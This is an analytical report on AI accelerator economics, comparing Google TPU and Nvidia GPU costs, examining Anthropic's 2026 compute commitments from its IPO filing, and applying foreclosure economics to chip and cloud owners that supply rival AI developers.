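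### How far to trust the figures

SemiAnalysis sells the cost models behind both comparisons and advertises them in its articles. The firm has also argued since 2023 that TPUs are better than the market thought. InferenceX measured the speeds, but the hourly costs are the firm's own estimates, and readers can't see most of the inputs without paying. The agreement between the two articles is weak confirmation because the same company estimated the costs in both.

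The choice of test also favoured Google somewhat. Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new software, and its engineers spent hundreds of hours on it, including some tuning for the exact loads that InferenceX uses. Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that models with awkward shapes need new code before a TPU can match a GPU. Nvidia's software has had years of such work, so Google's tuning may only have made the test fair. Still, a company that picks a model at random shouldn't expect the same result.

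Rival estimates exist, but they are poor. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found in late 2025 that the previous TPU, Trillium, gave a fifth of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues reply that Artificial Analysis used outside software only a couple of months old and Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, which no large customer pays. Both objections are fair, but a discount can't explain the whole gap, because Google would have had to charge $0.54 an hour to close it. Most of the dispute is therefore probably about software. In Google's own benchmarks, which Tom's Hardware cites, the same chip is about four times better value than Nvidia's H100.

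Trillium's limited memory may explain why competent people got such different answers. The chip has only two stacks of fast memory, compared with five on an H100, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Engineers who do this well get a lot of cheap arithmetic, while others lose time waiting for data. Ironwood has about six times as much memory per chip, which should make results depend less on the user's skill.

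Other published figures add little. Tom's Hardware attributes the 44 per cent saving to Google itself, but this looks like the SemiAnalysis estimate, which Patel and colleagues described as the cost from Google's perspective. The same article gives no source for its figure of up to 65 per cent savings from using custom chips for inference. It also reports Microsoft's claim that Maia 200 gives 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the best hardware already in Microsoft's fleet. Microsoft knows its own costs but is also promoting the chip.

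The best outside evidence is what buyers do. Anthropic has ordered hundreds of thousands of TPUs, and OpenAI reportedly got about 30 per cent off its Nvidia fleet because it could credibly threaten to buy TPUs too. Both facts are consistent with a real cost advantage, but companies also buy whatever chips they can get during a shortage.

The saving could shrink if Nvidia cut its margin. Suppose hardware makes up 70 of the 100 that a GB200 hour costs. If Nvidia cut its gross margin from 75 to 50 per cent, the hardware's price would halve and the hour would cost 65. Google's cost of 56 would still be lower, but a tenant paying 70 would pay less with Nvidia. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia prefers to invest in its big customers because an open price cut would alarm its shareholders.

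### Recovering the cost of a design

A company that designs a chip pays for engineers, software and the first manufacturing run before it saves anything. Few companies publish the total, so this estimate assumes a round $1 billion for each generation. It also assumes that the new chip costs its owner as little to run as a TPU costs Google, does the same work, and stays busy for four years, the low end of the four to five years that Patel and colleagues give as a cluster's useful life. The number of chips needed to recover the $1 billion depends on what the company would otherwise have used.

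| Alternative | Saving per chip-hour | Saving per chip over four years | Chips needed to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running GB200 servers | $1.01 | about $35,000 | about 28,000 |
| Renting Ironwoods at Anthropic's estimated rate | $0.32 | about $11,000 | about 90,000 |
| Buying Ironwood systems (September 2026 costs) | $0.18 | about $6,300 | about 160,000 |

The number of chips needed scales with the budget, so a $5 billion programme needs five times as many as a $1 billion one. Even 160,000 chips is modest for a frontier developer, because Anthropic alone committed to a million TPUs in 2025. But the table also shows that Google's decision to sell TPUs weakened the case for designing a competing chip. A company that can rent TPUs needs more than three times as many chips to justify designing its own as one that can only buy from Nvidia, and a company that can buy TPUs needs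 even more. For most companies smaller than the leading developers, renting or buying TPUs makes more sense than designing a chip.

The assumption that the chip works and arrives on time is harder to meet. If only one programme in three succeeds, it has to recover the cost of all three, so the break-even volume triples. A late chip can also lose its cost advantage. If a custom chip costs 56 against 100 for a GPU, its owner saves nothing when the chip does only 56 per cent of the work of the GPU it could have bought instead. This would happen if the chip matched a GB200 but arrived after Nvidia had improved its performance per dollar by a factor of 1.8.

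Several well-funded companies have run into this, including Tesla, which abandoned its Dojo processor. The chip had 50 billion transistors and an unusual design with 354 cores. About 20 engineers left the project and founded a start-up, DensityAI. Elon Musk said Tesla closed the project because its plans had converged on a later chip, AI6, which Samsung is to make under a $16.5 billion contract. Tesla still designs chips, but for running models rather than training them.

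Microsoft never used its first Maia chip at scale, and its second came late. In November 2025, before the second entered service, Patel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft was earning mediocre returns from renting out other companies' hardware, while Google's return on its Anthropic deal was far better.

Intel's Gaudi 3 had the same trouble with software, and Intel cut its shipment target by more than 30 per cent in 2024. Intel sells the chip to other firms, so it isn't evidence about the economics of designing chips for one's own use.

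The 44 per cent figure is for the seventh generation of Google's chip. The early generations were much less competitive, so the figure is not a good guide to what a newcomer can expect. Anthropic would have to do better with its first design than Google did with its own to match Google's current costs.

### From chip-hours to total costs

A cheaper chip reduces only one part of an AI company's spending. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the exact figures. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were $16.979 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $8.945 billion of that, or 53 per cent.

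A percentage saving on compute therefore becomes a saving about half as large on total costs. Suppose Anthropic had rented TPUs for all its work at 70 on the earlier scale, although it also uses Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. At Google's 56, its compute bill would have been a fifth, or $1.8 billion, smaller. That is a little over 10 per cent of total costs, and would have turned the loss into a profit of about $1.1 billion. On GB200s, at 100, the compute bill would have been $3.8 billion higher and total costs 23 per cent higher. By this rough reckoning, renting TPUs instead of GB200s would have saved Anthropic about twice as much as owning the design would have saved on top of that.

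Anthropic used most of its compute for research and development, and less than a third to serve customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving therefore cost less than $3 billion, or about 18 per cent of revenue. A firm with the same business that used its own chips to serve customers for a fifth less could cut its prices by less than 4 per cent before its profit fell. So Google's chips alone would not let it undercut Anthropic by much.

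The split also limits how far the InferenceX results apply. They measure serving speed, and serving accounts for under a third of this bill. They may also apply to research that consists of running AI models, but the only public source on training itself is the November 2025 model, which relies on an assumption about Anthropic's engineers.

The owner's cost advantage is worth more in research, where it pays for extra experiments. A company with Google's costs can run 25 per cent more experiments than a tenant can for the same money. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a 25 per cent gap equals two months' growth. A rival that had to use GB200s would be about five months behind. Neither gap looks decisive while investors keep funding such growth. If they stop, the owner will keep getting 25 per cent more for its money.

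Anthropic's compute costs have fallen relative to revenue by much more than any chip discount could achieve, because revenue has grown much faster than compute spending. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

The figure then went back up. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute cost $9.863 billion, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, according to Sacra, an investment research site. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation in its amended filing. It had taken a $2 billion charge for a donation scheme and spent $5 billion on short-term contracts,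 which cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts.

That was half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic did not disclose the size of the premium, but a 25 per cent premium would be $1 billion, about what Anthropic would have saved on the other half at Google's prices. How early a company signs for compute can therefore affect its costs as much as whether it designed the chip. By November Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

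## How could owning chips and clouds shut rivals out?

A developer that pays a quarter more than Google for compute can still compete while investors cover the difference. It is in worse trouble if a chip or cloud owner refuses to sell to it, gives it the oldest machines, or has already bought up the parts that any new chip needs. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) argues that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have both the means and the motive to hold competitors back, and that control of computing infrastructure helps them decide which companies succeed. The motive is less obvious than the means, because a supplier that turns a customer away loses that customer's money. Economists have debated this motive since the 1970s.

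### The cost of getting in

Rivals can be shut out even when no one behaves badly. A company that needs a few thousand chips can't recover the cost of designing its own, while a larger company can spread that cost over a million chips. These economies of scale keep a newcomer out when it can't win enough business to spread the fixed cost and can't rent or buy an equivalent from someone else.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find large economies of scale in the compute, data and talent behind frontier models, and think these may concentrate the market over time. Their September 2023 draft described a clear lead for OpenAI's GPT-4, but they had to revise that account by November 2024. By then, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers, and the top model would have beaten the fourth-ranked one in only 57.7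 per cent of comparisons. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a model as good as today's best costs far less to train six months later, so the high cost of the largest training runs does not protect the leaders for long. But they deliberately leave chips and clouds out of their analysis, and rivals still need computing hardware to catch up.

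If scale were closing the market, well-funded newcomers would keep failing even as demand grew, and the survivors would be those backed by a chip or cloud owner. The record is mixed. xAI entered the market with its own data centres of Nvidia GPUs, while OpenAI and Anthropic each grew using a much larger company's computers.

### Why turn away a paying customer?

*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines foreclosure as a dominant firm denying others proper access to an essential good in order to extend its power into a neighbouring market. A good is essential if users cannot cheaply make their own. The denial can be complete, or partial, as when the owner favours some customers over others. The idea goes back to a 1912 US Supreme Court case about a group of railway companies that controlled the bridge and terminal at St Louis and kept competitors out.

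In the 1970s the Chicago School of economists and lawyers argued against this idea. Suppose one company makes the only chip that can run frontier models. It can charge developers enough to collect all the profit from the models. Buying one developer and refusing to sell chips to the others would add no profit, and would lose the company some efficient customers.

Rey and Tirole reply that the chip owner usually can't collect the whole profit, because its customers don't trust it. In an invented example, an AI service sells at a price of 100 minus the total quantity sold, and each unit uses compute that costs the chip owner 20. The most profitable outcome is 40 units at a price of 60, which yields 1,600. The owner could sell two developers enough compute for 20 units each and charge each 1,200, all that it would earn. But once the first developer has signed, the owner can quietly sell the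 second enough for 30 units. The price then falls to 50. The second developer earns 1,500 and can pay that much, so the owner makes 100 more after covering the extra compute. The first developer has paid 1,200 but earns only 1,000.

The first developer expects this, so it won't pay 1,200. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) works out the outcome for such a market. In this example, each developer takes about 27 units, the price settles near 47, and the owner makes about 1,420. With five developers, it would make only about 890. If the owner buys one developer and stops supplying the rest, customers pay 60 instead of 47 and the owner makes the full 1,600, because any secret sale would now hurt its own subsidiary.

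This argument holds only if contracts are private and the chip has no good substitute. Large compute contracts are mostly confidential, but in 2026 a developer can choose among several accelerators. Hart and Tirole also consider a market with a second, less efficient supplier. In that case, the integrated owner still sells its rival as much as the second supplier would have, at a slightly lower price, so the rival survives.

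*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) makes a different argument for the case of two equally efficient suppliers. If one merges with a customer, it becomes less eager to sell to that customer's competitor, so the other supplier can raise its price. Hart and Tirole doubt that this would last. If compute costs 10 to supply and the other supplier charges 15, the merged firm could sell at 14 and earn 4 a unit, so its promise not to sell to the competitor isn't believable unless a contract or a reputation backs it.

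Bourreau, Hombert, Pouyet and colleagues (2010) revived part of the worry by showing that the price of an input can stay above cost even when several integrated firms compete to supply it, especially when competition in the final market is fierce. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out compute and build models, so a choice of three clouds doesn't guarantee a competitive price.

### The incentive test

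European merger reviewers ask whether a firm could shut rivals out, whether it would have an incentive to, and whether customers would suffer, according to Competition Policy International, a publisher on competition law. A firm has an incentive to refuse to sell compute to rivals only if the profit from the customers it gains exceeds the profit it loses on the unsold compute.

Suppose a cloud company designs its own chips and sells its own AI model. A rival developer with $20 billion in revenue rents $10 billion of compute a year from it. The cloud company earns $3 billion a year from this after all costs. When customers leave the rival, half of them switch to the cloud company's model, and the cloud company keeps 40 cents of every dollar they spend.

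If the rival has no other source of compute, the cloud company's refusal puts it out of business. The cloud company gains $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, and loses $3 billion. If the rival can instead move to Nvidia GPUs in someone else's data centre and loses only a tenth of its customers, the cloud company gains $1 billion of revenue and $0.4 billion of profit, but still loses $3 billion.

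| Situation (all figures invented, $ billion a year) | Profit on customers won | Compute profit lost | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has no other supplier | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Rival can use Nvidia GPUs or another cloud | 0.4 | 3.0 | −2.6 |
| No other supplier, and the cloud company re-lets 80% of the capacity | 4.0 | 0.6 | +3.4 |
| Other suppliers exist, and the cloud company re-lets 80% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
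| No other supplier, but the machines are already built and would stand idle | 4.0 | 8.0 | −4.0 |

The first two rows assume that the cloud company has not yet bought the machines, so it saves their cost by refusing the rival. In the last row it has already bought them, so refusing loses it nearly all the rent. In a chip shortage, refusing loses it little rent, because someone else will take the capacity at once. A shortage also leaves the rival with fewer places to go, so refusal is most tempting then.

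The result also depends on where the rival's customers go. In the first row, refusal is unprofitable if fewer than 37.5 per cent of them choose the cloud company's model (3 divided by 40 per cent of 20). With several strong developers in the market, the share may be lower than that. International Competition Network (2024) guidance for merger reviews lists this share, known as the diversion ratio, among the facts that agencies can use, along with market shares and profit margins.

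Agencies often lack direct evidence of how readily customers switch. Competition Policy International's *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (2020) suggests inferring it from profit margins. Low margins on the final product and high margins on the input are a sign that consumers switch easily and input buyers don't, so foreclosure would move many customers. AI looks a little like this, with high margins on Nvidia's chips and operating losses at developers. But low margins also make each customer worth less. If the hypothetical cloud company kept only 20 cents of each dollar, refusing to supply rivals would bring in $2 billion and still cost $3 billion.

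The table covers a single year, but a refusal that puts a rival out of business may raise profits for many years, which strengthens the motive to refuse. The motive is weaker if other tenants conclude that they are next. Rey and Tirole use this effect to explain why AT&T, the American telephone company, gave up its equipment business in 1995. Regional telephone companies bought much of that equipment and were about to compete with AT&T in telephone service. They had reason to fear that the equipment business would favour AT&T, and they could have bought elsewhere.

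An owner whose rival has alternatives will usually gain more by overcharging the rival than by refusing to supply it. If the hypothetical developer could replace its $10 billion of compute for $12 billion, the cloud company can ask for a little under $12 billion and keep the customer. The sign to look for is that the owner charges tenants who compete with it more than similar tenants who don't. American Airlines did this with Sabre, its booking system for travel agents. Hart and Tirole report that in 1981–82 it charged Eastern, which did not compete with it fiercely, $0.24 a booking, while it charged Delta, its competitor in Dallas, $1.32 and the price-cutter New York Air $2.00.

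### Favouring one's own when chips are short

An owner can also charge everyone the same price but serve itself first. Hart and Tirole call this case "scarce supplies". When suppliers cannot meet demand, merging with a customer ensures that the limited output goes to that customer. In their model, the merged supplier sells nothing to the independent rival unless its own unit already has all it can use. The supplier with the most capacity has the strongest motive to merge, and the remaining firms may merge in self-defence.

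In the 1960s, cement makers, who were short of customers rather than supplies, bought concrete firms to avoid being shut out by rivals. Alpha Portland Cement told its shareholders in 1963 that it did not want to buy concrete firms but would have to if its competitors' purchases threatened its position. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of a study by Korinek and Vipra, reports their concern that AI developers will have growing incentives to integrate with chip suppliers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chip projects fit that prediction, but a wish to save money would explain them equally well.

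Worse service is harder to spot than a high price. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to its AI model to app developers and also competes with them through an app of its own. The product is different, but a cloud owner faces the same trade-off. The company gives competitors slower or less reliable service when

α · m · s₁ · (1 − s₁ + s₂) > p · r.

Here α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the service, m is the company's profit margin on its own app, s₁ is that app's market share and s₂ is each competitor's. The left side measures the business the company wins by making competitors' apps worse. On the right, p is the price of access and r is how quickly competitors leave as quality falls.

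With invented values of 0.5 for α, 1.4 for m, 0.3 for s₁ and 0.2 for s₂, the left side is 0.19. With p at 0.25 and r at 0.5, the right side is 0.125, so the company degrades the service. If competitors leave twice as fast, the right side is 0.25 and the company doesn't degrade it. Besanson estimates that Google and OpenAI are in the position most favourable to foreclosure. These estimates rest partly on judgment about the inputs, and Besanson presents them as a comparison of risks, not as measurements.

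Besanson also describes a company that keeps its most capable model for chosen partners. A chip owner could similarly run its own models on each new generation of chips for months before tenants can rent them. This works only if chips are scarce and contracts promise tenants a number of chips but not which chips or when. Signs of this practice would be a long gap between the owner's first use and the tenants', or longer waits for tenants while the owner's use grows. An owner may have a good reason to go first, such as finding faults in a new system before customers do.

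A compute provider also learns about its tenants. A developer that orders capacity a year ahead reveals roughly how large its next training run will be and when it will start. The developer's daily usage shows how fast its business is growing. Hart and Tirole made the same point about the airline booking systems, whose owners could see every competitor's prices and empty seats in real time. They were less sure how this affected competition than how biased displays did.

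The information matters only if it passes from the people who run the cloud to the people who plan the models, and a company can block that path. Rey and Tirole mention that Nokia walled off the division that wrote its phone software, because competing phone makers used the software too. Outsiders would struggle to detect a leak. The best evidence would be launches or price cuts repeatedly timed just ahead of a tenant's, or staff who work on both the cloud and the models.

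### Ties that make leaving expensive

Switching costs can keep a customer with a supplier it would no longer choose. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes companies that have adapted their data, security processes and staff skills to one provider and would face large costs in moving. It also warns that a choice of many models can hide dependence on one cloud or chip supplier.

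The fees that clouds charge for moving data out hardly matter at the frontier. At a hypothetical rate of 5 cents a gigabyte, a developer with 100 petabytes of data would pay $5 million to move it out, which is trivial next to a compute bill in the billions. Rewriting software for a different chip is a more serious barrier. Anthropic has already done this work, since it runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. A smaller company with code for one chip and no compiler engineers is much more tied to that chip. Buyers are locked in when moving would cost more than it would save. One sign of this is that they stay put although equivalent compute is cheaper elsewhere.

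A cloud company's minority stake in a rival developer can work for or against the developer. A supplier that owns part of a rival loses money on its stake if it cuts the rival off. In the first row of the table, suppose the rival earns $3 billion a year and the cloud company owns 15 per cent of it. Refusal would then cost the cloud company another $0.45 billion, shrinking its gain from $1 billion to $0.55 billion. A one-third stake would eliminate the gain. Investors value fast-growing developers at many times their annual profit, so even a small stake could be a stronger deterrent than in this example.

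The danger comes from the conditions attached to the investment. If the developer has to spend the money on the investor's compute, a competing cloud must beat a price that the investor has in effect subsidised. Clouds that cannot afford to invest then lose the largest customers. Voting rights could also give the investor a say in where the developer buys. Patel and colleagues write that Google took no voting rights when it invested in Anthropic and accepted a 15 per cent cap on its holding. A stake shuts others out only if the terms restrict the developer's choices, so the clearest signs are a clause requiring the investor's consent to outside deals, or a developer that turns down cheaper capacity.

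### Booking the scarce parts ahead

A firm can also raise its competitors' costs by buying up an input they all need, as Riordan (2005) explains in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*. Where supply of the input can grow only at a higher price, a large buyer that orders more than it needs pushes the price up for everyone. If that buyer makes some of the input itself, it avoids part of the increase that its competitors have to pay. Riordan's theory is about integrated firms, but a long-term contract at a fixed price gives the same protection, and chip designers book packaging and high-bandwidth memory well in advance.

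Losing access to an input is probably a bigger problem for rivals than paying more for it. Akimitsu points out that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, a large rise in its price adds little to that cost, but losing the input stops production. If packaging were 5 per cent of the cost of an accelerator, doubling its price would raise the total by 5 per cent, but a designer with no packaging slots would ship nothing. Nvidia's 60 per cent of TSMC's packaging allocation therefore matters more for how much packaging it leaves to rivals than for any effect on price.

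Booking packaging or memory capacity in advance shuts rivals out only if suppliers cannot expand quickly. It may instead increase the supply available to rivals if the commitment persuades TSMC or a memory maker to build a new line. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators, so it would need most of the packaging even if it were not trying to shut anyone out. Slots that the holder leaves unused or resells, and bookings that run well ahead of shipments, would suggest hoarding rather than ordinary demand.

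Competition authorities have dealt with a similar problem in transport. Rey and Tirole describe a 65-year contract that gave British Rail and the French railway SNCF all of the Channel Tunnel's capacity for passenger and freight trains. The European Commission asked for a quarter of each company's share to go to new operators.

### Exclusion without a custom chip

Nvidia has no large cloud and makes little from its own models, yet it may be able to keep other chips out of data centres. In November 2025 Patel and colleagues listed seven smaller compute providers that Nvidia has invested in: CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together, Lambda, Firmus and Nscale. They wrote that all seven have an incentive to avoid competing hardware, including TPUs, AMD's GPUs and even Arista's network switches. That left Fluidstack and former cryptocurrency miners to host TPUs outside Google's own data centres.

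A small stake rarely lets an investor dictate what a company buys. Nvidia has more influence through its control over who gets its chips. A cloud that hosts TPUs may worry about its allocation of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, and Patel and colleagues expected more of these clouds to have to choose between hosting TPUs and protecting their Rubin supply. They cite no contract that forbids other chips, and a cloud may choose Nvidia because its customers ask for it. Comparing Nvidia's supply to a backed cloud before and after it starts hosting TPUs would give better evidence.

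Economists would treat such an arrangement as a form of exclusive dealing, which firms can use instead of a merger. Rey and Tirole's examples include Auckland's airport authority, which breached New Zealand's competition law by giving Avis and Hertz exclusive rights at the terminal. In the AI case, Google and Amazon are the most likely to be harmed, as sellers of custom chips.

### What integration gives to customers

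Owning several stages can also make the final product cheaper. In the earlier invented market, the price is 100 minus the quantity and compute costs 20 a unit. If there is one chip seller and one developer, and the seller charges a single price per unit, its most profitable price is 60. The developer adds its own margin, sells 20 units at 80, and makes 400, while the seller makes 800. If the two merge, their most profitable price is 60, at which they sell 40 units and make 1,600. Customers buy twice as much at a price a quarter lower, and the companies' combined profit rises by a third. Economists call the problem of two successive margins double marginalisation, and Joseph Spengler described it in 1950.

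Google is in a similar position to the merged firm, because it pays Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's larger one when it runs Gemini. Its cloud customers still pay Google's margin. Riordan notes that two independent firms can get the same result if the supplier charges a low price per unit and collects its profit as a fixed fee, so some of the gain does not require a merger. Nvidia invests in its customers instead of cutting prices, but this has the same effect only if the investment grows with each chip they buy, because a one-off investment does not make the next chip cheaper.

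Integration takes away some of the owner's flexibility. In the model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a merged company no longer pays a licence fee, so it puts more effort into adapting its AI model, but it cannot switch to an entrant's AI model that might be easier to adapt. Google would face a similar problem if Nvidia's chips became much better value than its own.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Riordan cites Hortacsu and Syverson's study of cement and concrete, which found that prices tended to fall and output to rise as local markets became more integrated. Cable television operators that owned premium film channels favoured them over competing channels, but also sold more subscriptions. Villas-Boas found no double margins in yoghurt. The cement result is the most encouraging, but Hart and Tirole trace the wave of cement mergers in the 1960s to excess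 capacity, so cement is a weak guide to an industry that is short of chips.

How a company became integrated also matters. Riordan argues that firms which build new assets usually expand a market, while those which buy existing ones may remove an independent supplier. Google built the TPU, so Goldstein and Salib treat it as a new entrant against Nvidia's near-monopoly. OpenAI got a discount of about 30 per cent on Nvidia hardware by threatening to buy TPUs, which shows that the competition is real. But packaging capacity limits how many accelerators the industry can make. While that lasts, each TPU takes up capacity that another designer could have used, so Google's entry gives buyers a second seller but not many more chips.

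## What has happened when chip owners supplied their rivals?

Google and Amazon sell compute to developers that compete with them, and they sold far more of it in 2025 and 2026 than before. There is no public sign that either turned a leading developer away. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed compute contracts at face value and lists $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The apparent lack of refusals fits the foreclosure test, under which refusing a customer is rarely profitable if the customer can go elsewhere. Higher prices, worse places in the queue and awkward conditions are harder to rule out, because companies rarely publish their contracts. The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which had to disclose some of its terms before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

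### Anthropic's orders

In October 2025, Anthropic ordered 400,000 Ironwood chips, which Patel and colleagues valued at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Anthropic could run these Google chips outside Google's buildings, because the racks would go to sites belonging to TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two cryptocurrency miners that had moved into AI hosting. Fluidstack would install and maintain the racks. The 600,000 rented chips were worth $42 billion to Google Cloud, or $70,000 each, which equals five years of continuous use at the $1.60 an hour that Anthropic is thought to pay.

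Amazon was supplying Anthropic on a similar scale through Project Rainier, its Trainium site in Indiana. Two competing chip owners had each built a large installation for the same rival, and Anthropic could shift at least some work between them.

Even so, Anthropic ran short of computing capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for more after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork. The table shows the largest resulting commitments. The figures for the three big clouds come from the amended filing of 2 November, which Sean (2026) analyses in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The other terms come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, and Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

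| Supplier | Commitment ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | 16.5 | To July 2033; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | 11.0 | To April 2036; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | 6.7 | To mid-2033; Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | about 37 at full delivery | Into 2029; either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
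| Data centres Anthropic leases through partners | 125.2 | about 25 | Five years' rent, excluding interest |
| More TPU capacity, for delivery in 2028–2031 | 125 to 150 (estimate) | varies | Depends on delivery, price and deployment |

Press reports gave very different totals because they counted different rows. Forlini's $567 billion is the top of a range that combines $417 billion of contracts with the later TPU capacity. Adding the SpaceXAI rentals and the leases gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which is probably how Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) arrived at roughly $800 billion. A week later the amended filing gave $895.4 billion. All these totals include payments that Anthropic may never make. The firmest part is the $276.2 billion of minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the machines.

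These are large sums for a company of Anthropic's size. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. But Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could pay the next year's bills several times over.

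The minimums make it harder for other clouds to win Anthropic's business. If a competing cloud offered the same compute as Google for a fifth less, Anthropic would gain nothing by moving work that falls under the Google minimum, because it would pay Google anyway. Competitors can bid only for spending above the minimums. The three minimums average $34 billion a year, about half of what falls due in the coming year, so much of Anthropic's business is still open to others. The open share will grow if Anthropic keeps expanding and shrink if it stalls.

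Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI looks the most fragile. Once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will owe it $3.1 billion a month, more than the average minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. From early 2027 SpaceXAI could take the machines back for its own models on 90 days' notice, but it would lose a lot of money. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the contract's yearly value at 63 per cent of the revenue of SpaceX, its parent company. Anthropic can also cancel, so the arrangement may suit both sides as a stopgap until Anthropic receives the capacity from its longer contracts.

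### Investments with conditions

Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic. Patel and colleagues had reported that Google accepted a 15 per cent cap and no votes. The filing confirms this and gives the caps as 14.99 per cent for Google and 12 per cent for Amazon. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly strategic business partners. A company that the founders control will hold 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the directors. So even with ordinary shares, Google and Amazon could not direct where Anthropic buys its chips. The lack of votes protects Anthropic more than the caps do, because each investor can waive its own cap.

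The conditions on new funding give the investors more influence. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic shares and to provide up to $20 billion more before the end of 2030. Access to the additional $20 billion depends on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in its compute agreements with third parties. Zinner reports that Google can defer money tied to the revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded.

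Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic shares in April 2026 and offered $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion. Each step depends on compute milestones, but accounts differ on who has to meet them. Zinner says Anthropic does, while Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites Amazon's quarterly report as saying that Amazon meets them by delivering compute. If the second account is right, a late delivery by Amazon would leave Anthropic short of both chips and cash.

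Broadcom's money is the most restricted. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on equipment it leases to Anthropic, which can't draw cash or use the money for anyone else's hardware. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent during what the agreement calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt every quarter, so at 9 per cent, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. This is expensive credit for a company with over $130 billion in hand, but it lets Anthropic take chips now and pay later. A competing chip supplier would have to offer similar credit or a lower price.

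A supplier's stake in a developer can also discourage it from cutting the developer off. Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. If cutting Anthropic off lowered the value of that stake by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. Those payments matter little to Amazon because they are 1.5 per cent of its revenue. The drawback for customers is that an owner that profits from Claude has less reason to compete hard against it with its own models.

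### What Anthropic says about its suppliers

In the filing, Anthropic calls its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex". It warns investors that the three need compute for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". They might also learn how Anthropic's business works from its usage, and that knowledge "could inform their competitive strategies". Forlini quotes these passages, which closely match two of the mechanisms economists describe.

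A company about to sell shares has good legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong, so Anthropic's growth is better evidence than these warnings of what its suppliers have done so far. Its compute bill rose by 77 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, which could not have happened if suppliers had been holding back machines on a large scale. Revenue grew 47 per cent over the same period. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did badly that quarter compared with OpenAI, but attributes this mostly to how useful its models were.

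Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic pays more than tenants that don't compete with its suppliers, because Anthropic blacked out the prices per pod of chips in the contracts it published. It also blacked out Google's revenue targets and the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's milestones.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors. It has spent years working on software that assigns each job to the chips that suit it, whether TPUs, Trainium or GPUs from Nvidia or AMD. It has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute. The $125.2 billion of rent in the table is for this programme, which Anthropic expects to account for a growing share of its compute spending.

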